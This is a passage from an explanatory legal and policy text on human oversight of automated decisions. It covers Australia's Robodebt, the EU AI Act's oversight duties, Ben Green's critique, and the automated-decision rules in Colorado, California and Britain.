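Another proposal is to name an official who is responsible for each system. Australian social security law already came close to this, since it treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary, but that did not lead anyone to check the calculations. Naming an official is useful only if that person must sign a statement about the system's legal basis and error rate, and can stop the system without a minister's permission. A middle manager who controls neither the budget nor the design would instead become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

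The Royal Commission recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate former agency heads, so that they could not avoid an inquiry by leaving their jobs.

### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations keep records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to the investigation of its results. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. For example, an official must consider every relevant fact and no irrelevant ones. A judge can check this from a list of a system's inputs without understanding the model. In the Robodebt scheme, the relevant fact was fortnightly income, but the list would have shown an annual figure.

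For Robodebt, a reviewable file might have contained:

- the 2014 legal advice, and the name and reasons of whoever decided to go ahead without a new law
- the results of the 2015 trials, including the low response rate
- for each debt, the income figure, the period it covered, and whether anyone had seen a payslip
- the number of debts that staff or the tribunal later reduced, and why

Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because a reader can miss an important document among thousands. They say records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate to their purpose and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The Royal Commission needed ten months and a large staff to make sense of its 958,000 documents, and no ordinary court could do that for one person's debt.

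However, missing records were only a small part of the trouble with Robodebt. The 2014 advice existed, but the Ombudsman did not see it at first because Social Services chose what to send. Reviewability therefore depends on outsiders being able to get records without relying on the department to select them. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would help. Officials would have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, the tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions, and departments would have three months to complete a draft legal advice or record why they had not.

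Better records might also have changed the outcome for Withnell and Wilson. Investigators had to rely on testimony to establish what the two had known, and prosecutors cannot use that testimony. They could probably have used a signed statement from 2015 about whether the scheme involved averaging.

The government has restored an advisory council on administrative decisions and given the Ombudsman more money, according to The Adviser's *Robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement*. Terry Carney is a legal scholar and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he says he thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Holmes likewise doubted that new rules would be enough while politicians kept setting taxpayers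 against welfare recipients.

The Royal Commission also proposed a public body to audit automated decisions, and the government agreed to consider it. Such a body could have checked Robodebt during the 2015 trials, without waiting for complaints, by picking 100 averaged debts at random, obtaining the pay records from employers, and counting how many debts were wrong. Compliance officers had been reviewing nearly 400 files a week before the scheme replaced them, so checking 100 debts would have taken them about two days.

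## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight and its critics

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require human oversight of much of the software that affects people's income, work and liberty. Developers will have to build systems that people can oversee, and the organisations that use them will have to assign people to do it. Neither duty applies yet, and critics doubt that people can provide the oversight the Act will require.

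### Which decisions are high-risk

The duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that must already pass an outside inspection under EU law. Software that reads mammograms would usually fall into this group because it is a medical device. The others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The listed uses include filtering job applications, ending someone's work contract, deciding who is eligible for benefits, and scoring creditworthiness.

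The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classified as high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. A developer can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, but not if it profiles people. A city probably could not exempt a model like Rotterdam's by arguing that it merely prepares an investigation, since scoring someone on 315 personal facts is profiling. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU would make the final ruling.

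The Act also leaves out some harmful software. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and the European Commission points out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Robodebt divided a yearly income by 26, so a European version would probably fall outside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover it, because that article applies to any kind of software.

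### What developers must build in

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which lists five things the overseer must be able to do. For a lending model, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a loan officer |
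|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The manual tells her that the model learned from very few applicants under 25 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The training material shows her how often officers confirm wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 18 percent is a chance of default, not the model's confidence in its answer |
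| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve the loan despite the score |
| Interrupt the system | She can halt the model, and new applications then wait for a person |

The developer has to provide for these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it is about awareness, and doctors have followed wrong advice from software despite their training.

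Article 14 refers to a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easy to picture for an industrial robot, but harder to achieve for a bank's lending model. If the bank stops the model after dismissing most of its loan officers, applicants may wait weeks for an answer. The button is useful only if the bank keeps enough staff to take over, which a rule about software design cannot guarantee.

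### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Unlocking a phone does not count, because the phone only checks that its user is who they claim to be. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Under the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

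However, if EU or national lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

### What deployers must do

The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full. A bank that uses a high-risk lending model will have to:

- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support"
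- follow the developer's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the model, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the model's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the model to make decisions about them or to help make them

Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and public authorities may not use one that is missing from the EU's database.

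Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its staff, so it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The "support" it requires might include enough time, but the text doesn't say so. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can show who is assigned to check the model, but not whether that person has time to do it.

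### One applicant under two laws

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant an 18 percent chance of default, and a loan officer considers the file properly and refuses the loan. The refusal is not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably gives the applicant no rights, unless the officer relied so heavily on the score that the score itself counts as the decision. In either case, the AI Act requires the developer to explain the model's limits, and the bank to train the officer, give her the authority to disagree, keep the logs and tell the applicant about the model.

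When software refuses a loan without human involvement, both the AI Act and the GDPR apply, but only the GDPR entitles the applicant to have a person review the refusal. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require anyone to read a particular file. A bank could arguably comply by appointing a competent overseer who monitors monthly figures and can reverse individual results or stop the model. The AI Act therefore does not replace the GDPR's right to human intervention, though it protects applicants in cases the GDPR misses, where a person and software both contribute to the decision.

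### The delay to December 2027

The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU published an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and sets 2 August 2028 as the date for systems that are high-risk because they are products or parts of products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

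The wording of Articles 14 and 26 is unchanged. For some products, though, the Commission can limit Article 14 and other requirements where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which.

The rules for systems already in use may matter more than the delay. If a bank puts a lending model into service on 1 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if someone later makes "significant changes" to its design, while a model put into service a day later must comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private companies have no such deadline. Developers and deployers must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, though under the amendment they need not guarantee a particular level of understanding.

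### The proposal to reword Article 22

The change to Article 22 of the GDPR is a separate proposal in the same wider package and has not become law. The Commission wants to let companies make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* puts it.

There is a reasonable case for the change. With enough staff, people could make almost any lending decision, so the contract exception almost never applies under the present test, which requires that there be no other way. Many customers would also rather have an answer in seconds. But if a bank could use the exception even when a loan officer was available, it is hard to say what "necessary" would still rule out.

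EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the new article would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions and give companies much more discretion. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle. The member states and the European Parliament must still agree on a text. If the change passes as the Commission proposed it, the AI Act will not fill the gap, since it does not require a person to take part in each decision.

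### Green's survey of oversight rules

Ben Green, who also criticised the fairness debate over COMPAS as too narrow, thinks that rules of this kind rest on an assumption nobody has tested. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

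| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR | An agency can escape by adding a nominal reviewer |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

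Accounts of meaningful human oversight usually require that people be free to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider everything relevant. Green replies that judges already have this freedom and often use it badly, and that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. On the third requirement, he cites experiments in which seeing a risk score changed what people thought the decision was about, beyond any tendency to obey the score. Judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight in simulated bail and sentencing decisions after seeing one.

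Green doubts that training can solve the problem, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its work, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green's evidence shows that lawmakers should not take effective oversight for granted, but his claim that people cannot reliably provide it is too strong, at least today. He acknowledges the study in which Allegheny's hotline workers resisted miscalculated scores. Since then, a randomised trial has found fewer injuries among children whose social workers could consult a score, and Swedish radiologists have filtered out many of their software's false alarms. Researchers tested particular tools and routines in those settings, so a legislature can't assume that people in a benefits office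 will do as well with different ones.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green also objects that a human check makes it easier to adopt software that nobody should be using. Officials can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people, then respond to complaints about its errors by saying that people have the final say. Austria's employment service did roughly this with software that helped decide what support job seekers got. The service advertised the system's precision and objectivity but also called it a mere "second opinion".

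The court in the Loomis case contradicted itself in a similar way. It accepted the use of COMPAS because better information might improve sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because COMPAS had supposedly not changed it. Showing judges a score can improve sentences only if the score is allowed to change some of them.

A human check can also shift blame from those who make or buy a system to those who use it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators were careless, but they hadn't decided to buy the software. Green thinks police should not use facial recognition at all, however well they check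 the matches.

This also limits what better oversight can achieve. A perfect reviewer would catch every wrong match, but the police would still scan the faces of everyone who walked past. People who object to the scanning would find it harder to persuade others once the system stopped making visible mistakes.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which a government agency has to justify a system before using it. The agency would first write a report on whether the decision should involve the algorithm. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much the decision requires individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is one that outsiders can examine and that rigorous tests show to be accurate and fair for this task.

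| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to work with software, it would have to test the two together. Green suggests running cheap online experiments with members of the public first, then testing the officials who would use the system, and monitoring those officials after launch, for example by comparing their overrides across racial groups.

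The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a procedure like this for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on what they want to use and why, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. Green thinks national agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and answer them, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

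Green's rules would have given Amsterdam's elected councillors a vote on Smart Check before its pilot began. The city did much of the testing Green recommends, but the benefit recipients it consulted could only advise it to stop, and councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start.

A vote is weaker protection when the people affected are few or unpopular. Ministers approved Robodebt, and attacking supposed welfare cheats was politically popular at the time. Requiring evidence would probably have helped more there, since testing income averaging against real payslips would have exposed the error. Green's public vote also has no obvious equivalent for a bank or an employer, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from them.

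The AI Act bans certain uses of AI and sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they go on sale. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to test whether the people assigned to oversee a system catch its mistakes.

### Accountability and individual attention

Most of Green's evidence is about whether people improve decisions, but supporters of human oversight also value it for other reasons. One is that a named person can be asked to explain what happened. This is useful if that person had the power to change the result, but otherwise naming them mainly protects whoever chose the system, as in Detroit.

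The other is that people, such as the widow who wants to explain her missed payments, are owed individual attention. Green partly agrees. He accepts that decisions requiring ethical judgement about someone's circumstances need a person, and would keep software out of many of them. He would give routine decisions to a trustworthy algorithm, perhaps with some supervision. A defender of individual attention could accept this too, provided an applicant who thinks her case is not routine can reach someone with the power to decide it.

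### Making oversight work

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, agrees with much of Green's diagnosis but tries to repair human oversight. The paper adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the results to be fair.

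Poland's job centres show how an organisation can fail on several of these at once. From 2014 to 2019, their software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Redesigning the screen would not have given these advisers the freedom to disagree with the software.

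Employers can also shape what overseers want. Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, reported in 2025 on experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system that was not, and others saw none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. So a bank that tells its loan officers to protect profits should not expect them to correct a model that protects profits at the expense of some group.

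The EDPS suggests that overseers record their own judgement before they see the software's, at least where time allows, and practise on examples of the system's failures. It also discusses having two people decide, either in parallel, without knowing each other's answer, or in sequence. Deciding in sequence allows a more reflective review but makes their judgements somewhat less independent.

People who oversee a system that rarely fails find it hard to stay alert. Airport security partly addresses this with threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. This keeps screeners attentive and gives their managers a record of what they miss.

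The EDPS also describes how Johann Laux, who helped draw the distinction between people in and on the loop, proposes to build distrust into institutions. Organisations would have to justify each system and publish tests of their human oversight, auditors would serve limited terms, more than one person or body would take part in decisions, and people could go to court. The proposal resembles Green's plan, but Laux keeps more of the human checks and has others monitor them.

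### When oversight counts as effective

Developers and deployers still don't know how good oversight must be. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide that works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, and the Commission has promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check compliance. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but has to observe or test the person overseeing it to find out whether she resists automation bias.

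Testing takes many cases. Suppose a bank copies the airports and adds 50 files with known errors to an officer's queue, and she catches 35 of them, or 70 percent. With so few files, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. To narrow it to 5 points, the bank would need about 320 planted files. It could pool the results of several officers, but then it would learn little about any one of them.

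Article 14 doesn't specify whether catching 70 percent of the model's errors is enough. That percentage can't be the only measure, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. The bank also has to count the correct recommendations she wrongly rejects, and compare the final decisions with those of the model alone. As with Uber's reviewers, the rate at which officers override the model is weak evidence of how well they oversee it. In Spain, auditors found that police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases, but that figure can't show by itself whether the police were careless. Green adds that a system that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

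The European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and making decisions fairer, which is a sensible standard for a safety measure. But a bank officer who listens to an applicant for ten minutes and then rightly confirms a refusal has not changed the outcome, so a test based on outcomes alone would give the bank a reason to stop holding such conversations. Regulators should therefore require both evidence that the checks catch errors and a chance for applicants to be heard, whether or not hearing them improves outcomes.

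### Language models that act as agents

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that produces a score for a person to act on. A language model acting as an agent, however, can carry out a whole task, such as reading job applications, looking up the applicants, ranking them and writing to those it rejects. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat the parts of such a process as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A developer therefore can't escape the Act by splitting the work among several agents that each do something harmless.

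The developer of a general-purpose model may not have intended it for hiring. The European Commission writes that a developer who promotes a product for almost any task cannot rely on its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses. If the developer has excluded them clearly and consistently, and an employer uses the model to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the developer's duties. It would then have to ensure that people can oversee the system, as Article 14 requires, although it probably has no access to the model's inner workings.

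It is also less clear what the overseer should look at. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps for each of 2,404 applications, the average number per position in the pymetrics study. A recruiter who spent ten seconds approving each of the 72,120 steps would need about 200 hours. If she sees only the final shortlist, she can't tell whether the agent confused an applicant with someone with the same name at step four. The agent can describe what it did, but a fluent description may leave out the mistake, so she also needs a log of the pages it opened and the messages it sent.

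A stop button helps less once the agent has acted. Stopping it after it has sent 500 rejections does not recall them, and some of those applicants will have accepted other jobs. The employer could let the agent read, search and draft freely but hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it. At two minutes per application, she would still need about 80 hours to review all 2,404, and an employer that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to give her 20 hours instead.

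## Notice, explanation and appeal in the laws of Colorado, California and Britain

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that build and use a system. Colorado took a similar approach in 2024 but abandoned most of it before it applied. Its replacement law mainly gives people rights they can use after a decision has gone against them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 of the GDPR in February 2026. The three laws differ most in how they treat decisions that a person makes with advice from software.

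### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law was the first broad American state law on AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Byte Back, 2026). Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law from the start and called for changes before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers first postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

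On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which the state Senate had passed by 34 votes to 1. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first that it "was pretty aggressive", as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports. The law firms Davis Polk and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) have listed what disappeared, and most of it concerned what companies had to do before anyone complained:

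| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notify the attorney general of problems | Yes | No |
| Tell people that software will influence a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
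| Offer review by a person | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. Workday is arguing in court over whether a vendor can be responsible for it, and Colorado's new law settles part of that question. A developer can be liable for discrimination if a customer used its software as intended, and a court must divide the fault between the developer and the customer. Contract clauses that make one pay for the other's discrimination are generally void.

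### The xAI lawsuit and the federal government

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer. Mills described the lawsuit as continuing in October, although the legislature had by then repealed the provisions it challenged.

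The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name, claiming it might force AI models to give false answers.

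An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Colorado also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the part of its law attacked in the order. In *A view from DC*, written on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected both states' rules to start on 1 January.

### What Colorado will require

The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It does not cover criminal justice, so it would not help a defendant like Eric Loomis. It also excludes fraud prevention, and a welfare office with a model like Rotterdam's might try to use that exclusion.

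Software falls under the law when it "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The definition does not require machine learning, so a program that averaged incomes, as Robodebt did, could qualify.

The deployer must tell people about the software beforehand, but a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's role, and tell the person how to get more information, correct the data and ask for a review. The deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

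People can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Suppose a bank refuses an applicant partly because of a payment missed by someone else with the same name. She can have the missed payment removed from her data but has no right to have the score corrected. The correction helps her only if the bank runs the model again or someone reconsiders the refusal.

Colorado defines human review more fully than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the output and its limits. They must also not "default to the system output". These conditions would exclude a reviewer who just confirms a fraud flag. However, the deployer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender could argue that half an hour of an officer's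 time costs more than a small loan would earn.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The draft rules and their critics

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. His department published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. The statute requires a description of the decision, and the August draft would also require the principal reasons for it, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The same draft sets out when a human review counts as meaningful and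 what to consider in judging whether offering one is commercially reasonable.

The drafters' hardest question was how to tell whether software influenced a person. The August draft offered two competing tests, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains. The October draft presumes that the software influenced the decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that its employee independently reviewed substantial information, or that it applied a fixed cut-off to everyone.

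The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, argued in July for a looser test. It said that a person who exercises independent judgement should not trigger the law, even if that person often agrees with the software. In its view, the test should be whether the person can override the software in practice, regardless of how often she does. In October Crenshaw (2026) added on its behalf that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy".

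The statistical point is correct. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications and should refuse 300 of them. A loan officer and the software each correctly judge 90 percent of the applications that should be refused and 90 percent of the others, and their mistakes are independent. The officer looks at the software's answers but gives them no weight. Both will refuse 243 of the 300 applications that should be refused and 7 of the 700 that should not. The officer will refuse 340 applications, so the presumption would cover 250 of her 340 refusals, although the software influenced none of them.

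But it is only a presumption, and the lender holds all the evidence that could rebut it. The lender could have officers record a provisional decision before they open the score. The Chamber's test would be easy to satisfy on paper, as the overworked advisers in Poland's job centres show.

Crenshaw's complaint about timing is stronger. Companies will get the final rules shortly before they must comply, and the attorney general has promised only in general terms to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least twelve months, and other business groups also asked for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber also objects to a rule that people who ask for their data must receive their final score, because competitors or fraudsters might use the scores to work out how the model works.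 That is possible if someone collects thousands of scores, as noyb did with CRIF's, but people can hardly challenge their own scores without seeing them.

By contrast, Kara Williams, counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm, although EPIC calls the draft a positive step. Better rules could fix only part of this problem, because the attorney general cannot remove "commercially reasonable" from the statute or give people a right to sue under it.

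### California's test of human involvement

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

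Software counts under the California rules only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person is involved if she meets all three of these conditions:

- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

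If nobody does this, the business must notify people before or when it collects their data. The notice must say which kinds of information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what part people play in the decision, and what happens to those who opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the software processed her information, what output it gave, and how the business used that output.

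The business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a reviewer with authority to overturn it. The business can choose which to offer, and most lenders will probably prefer appeals because they require less staff time. If 10,000 people apply and 10 percent opt out, staff must decide 1,000 applications from the beginning. If the lender offers appeals instead, and 10 percent of the 3,000 people it refuses appeal, staff must review 300. An appeal is usually worse for the applicant because it comes after the refusal and the reviewer already knows what the software concluded.

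Some businesses do not have to offer either. One exception covers hiring and admissions software that only assesses a person's ability to perform, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer using tests like the pymetrics games could try to rely on this exception. The rules for firing and discipline become stricter in July 2027, when SB 947 will require corroboration even if a manager makes the decision.

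### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including the article that generally prohibits solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Article 22C sets out the safeguards for all significant automated decisions. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them.

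A British lender that uses ordinary financial data therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It can let software refuse applicants if it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This goes further than the European Commission's proposal for the EU, which would still require some basis such as a contract. But applicants lose less protection than it may seem, because the old prohibition was of little use to them if the lender could fit an exception, and their practical protection was already the right to reach a person.

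### One refusal under three laws

Suppose a lender's software estimates that an applicant has an 18 percent chance of default and recommends refusal. An employee opens the file, sees the recommendation and signs the refusal after ten seconds. The employee has full authority to approve the loan but has considered only the score.

In the second version, another employee knows what the score means and where it tends to go wrong. She reads the payslips and bank statements, calls the applicant about a missed payment, and spends 40 minutes on the file. She concludes that the applicant's other debts are too high, and the score makes her more confident in refusing, so the applicant gets the same result as in the first version.

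| | Signed in ten seconds | Refused after a real review |
|---|---|---|
| California | Covered: notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | Not covered |
| Britain | Covered: information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Not covered by Article 22C |
| Colorado | Covered: notice, explanation, correction, and review where commercially reasonable | Still covered, because the score affected the decision |

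In California, the first employee fails the second part of the test, and the second employee passes all three parts. Britain's shorter test gives the same results. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, but that a company might still fall outside the law if a reviewer looks at all the inputs and applies independent judgement. If the second employee had decided to refuse before she opened the score, the lender could probably rebut the presumption.

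A real bank may be exempt from California's rules in both versions. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank holds about its customers. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects Colorado's rules to influence AI policy more widely, partly because they cover data that California exempts. A federal law also requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and in Colorado they can add the new information to the same letter.

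In California and Britain, a lender that reviews applications properly has fewer duties. This makes sense if the review is real, because the applicant has already had the attention that an appeal would give her. But the lender decides whether its own review is good enough. If it wrongly believes that a ten-second review is enough, it sends no notice, and the applicant may never learn that she could have contested an automated decision. Uber's drivers needed two rounds in court to challenge a similar claim.

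The Colorado applicant learns about the software in both versions, so she can at least ask what the reviewer did. The disadvantage is that careful lenders must send the same explanations as careless ones, and people who receive such a letter with every refusal may stop reading them. On balance, Colorado has the better rule for notices, which are cheap to send, and California has the better rule for appeals, because a second review costs much more and adds less if the first was thorough.

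### Officials who follow a recommendation

British law may offer more when the decision-maker is a public authority. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies on AI advice has a duty to find out whether relying on the system is justified.

The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 a newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education minister ordered the council to carry out the plan. He thought it had too little time to select the pupils because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

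Huq extends this from the facts of a case to the tool that assesses them. When AI materially influences a decision, the official should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, and the more the official relies on it, the more inquiry is reasonable. On this view, an official who stops someone's benefit after a fraud model flags the claim would need to know whether anyone had tested the model on such claims.

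Later cases have kept the duty limited. In a 2014 case, the court held that the authority decides how far to inquire. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, facts about that system become central to a rational decision.

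Huq's argument is persuasive, but it relies on cases that did not involve AI. It would work best where damaging evidence already exists, such as the British welfare department's internal finding that its fraud model treated groups differently. An official who had never asked about such a finding would be hard to defend. The argument would be weaker if nobody had tested the system, because an authority could say that it had reasonably trusted the supplier. The duty also would not help the loan applicant, because it binds public bodies and not private lenders.

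### Impact assessments

All these rights depend on someone using them. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 applicants because it misreads one employer's payslips. If one in twenty of them asks for a review and the reviewers catch every mistake, 15 get their loans and 285 do not, and none of the 15 can see that the error affected anyone else.

An impact assessment is meant to find such problems earlier. The organisation writes down what the system will do, whom the system could harm and how the organisation plans to prevent that harm. Colorado no longer requires these assessments. California requires a risk assessment from businesses whose software makes significant decisions without human involvement, but they need not publish it.

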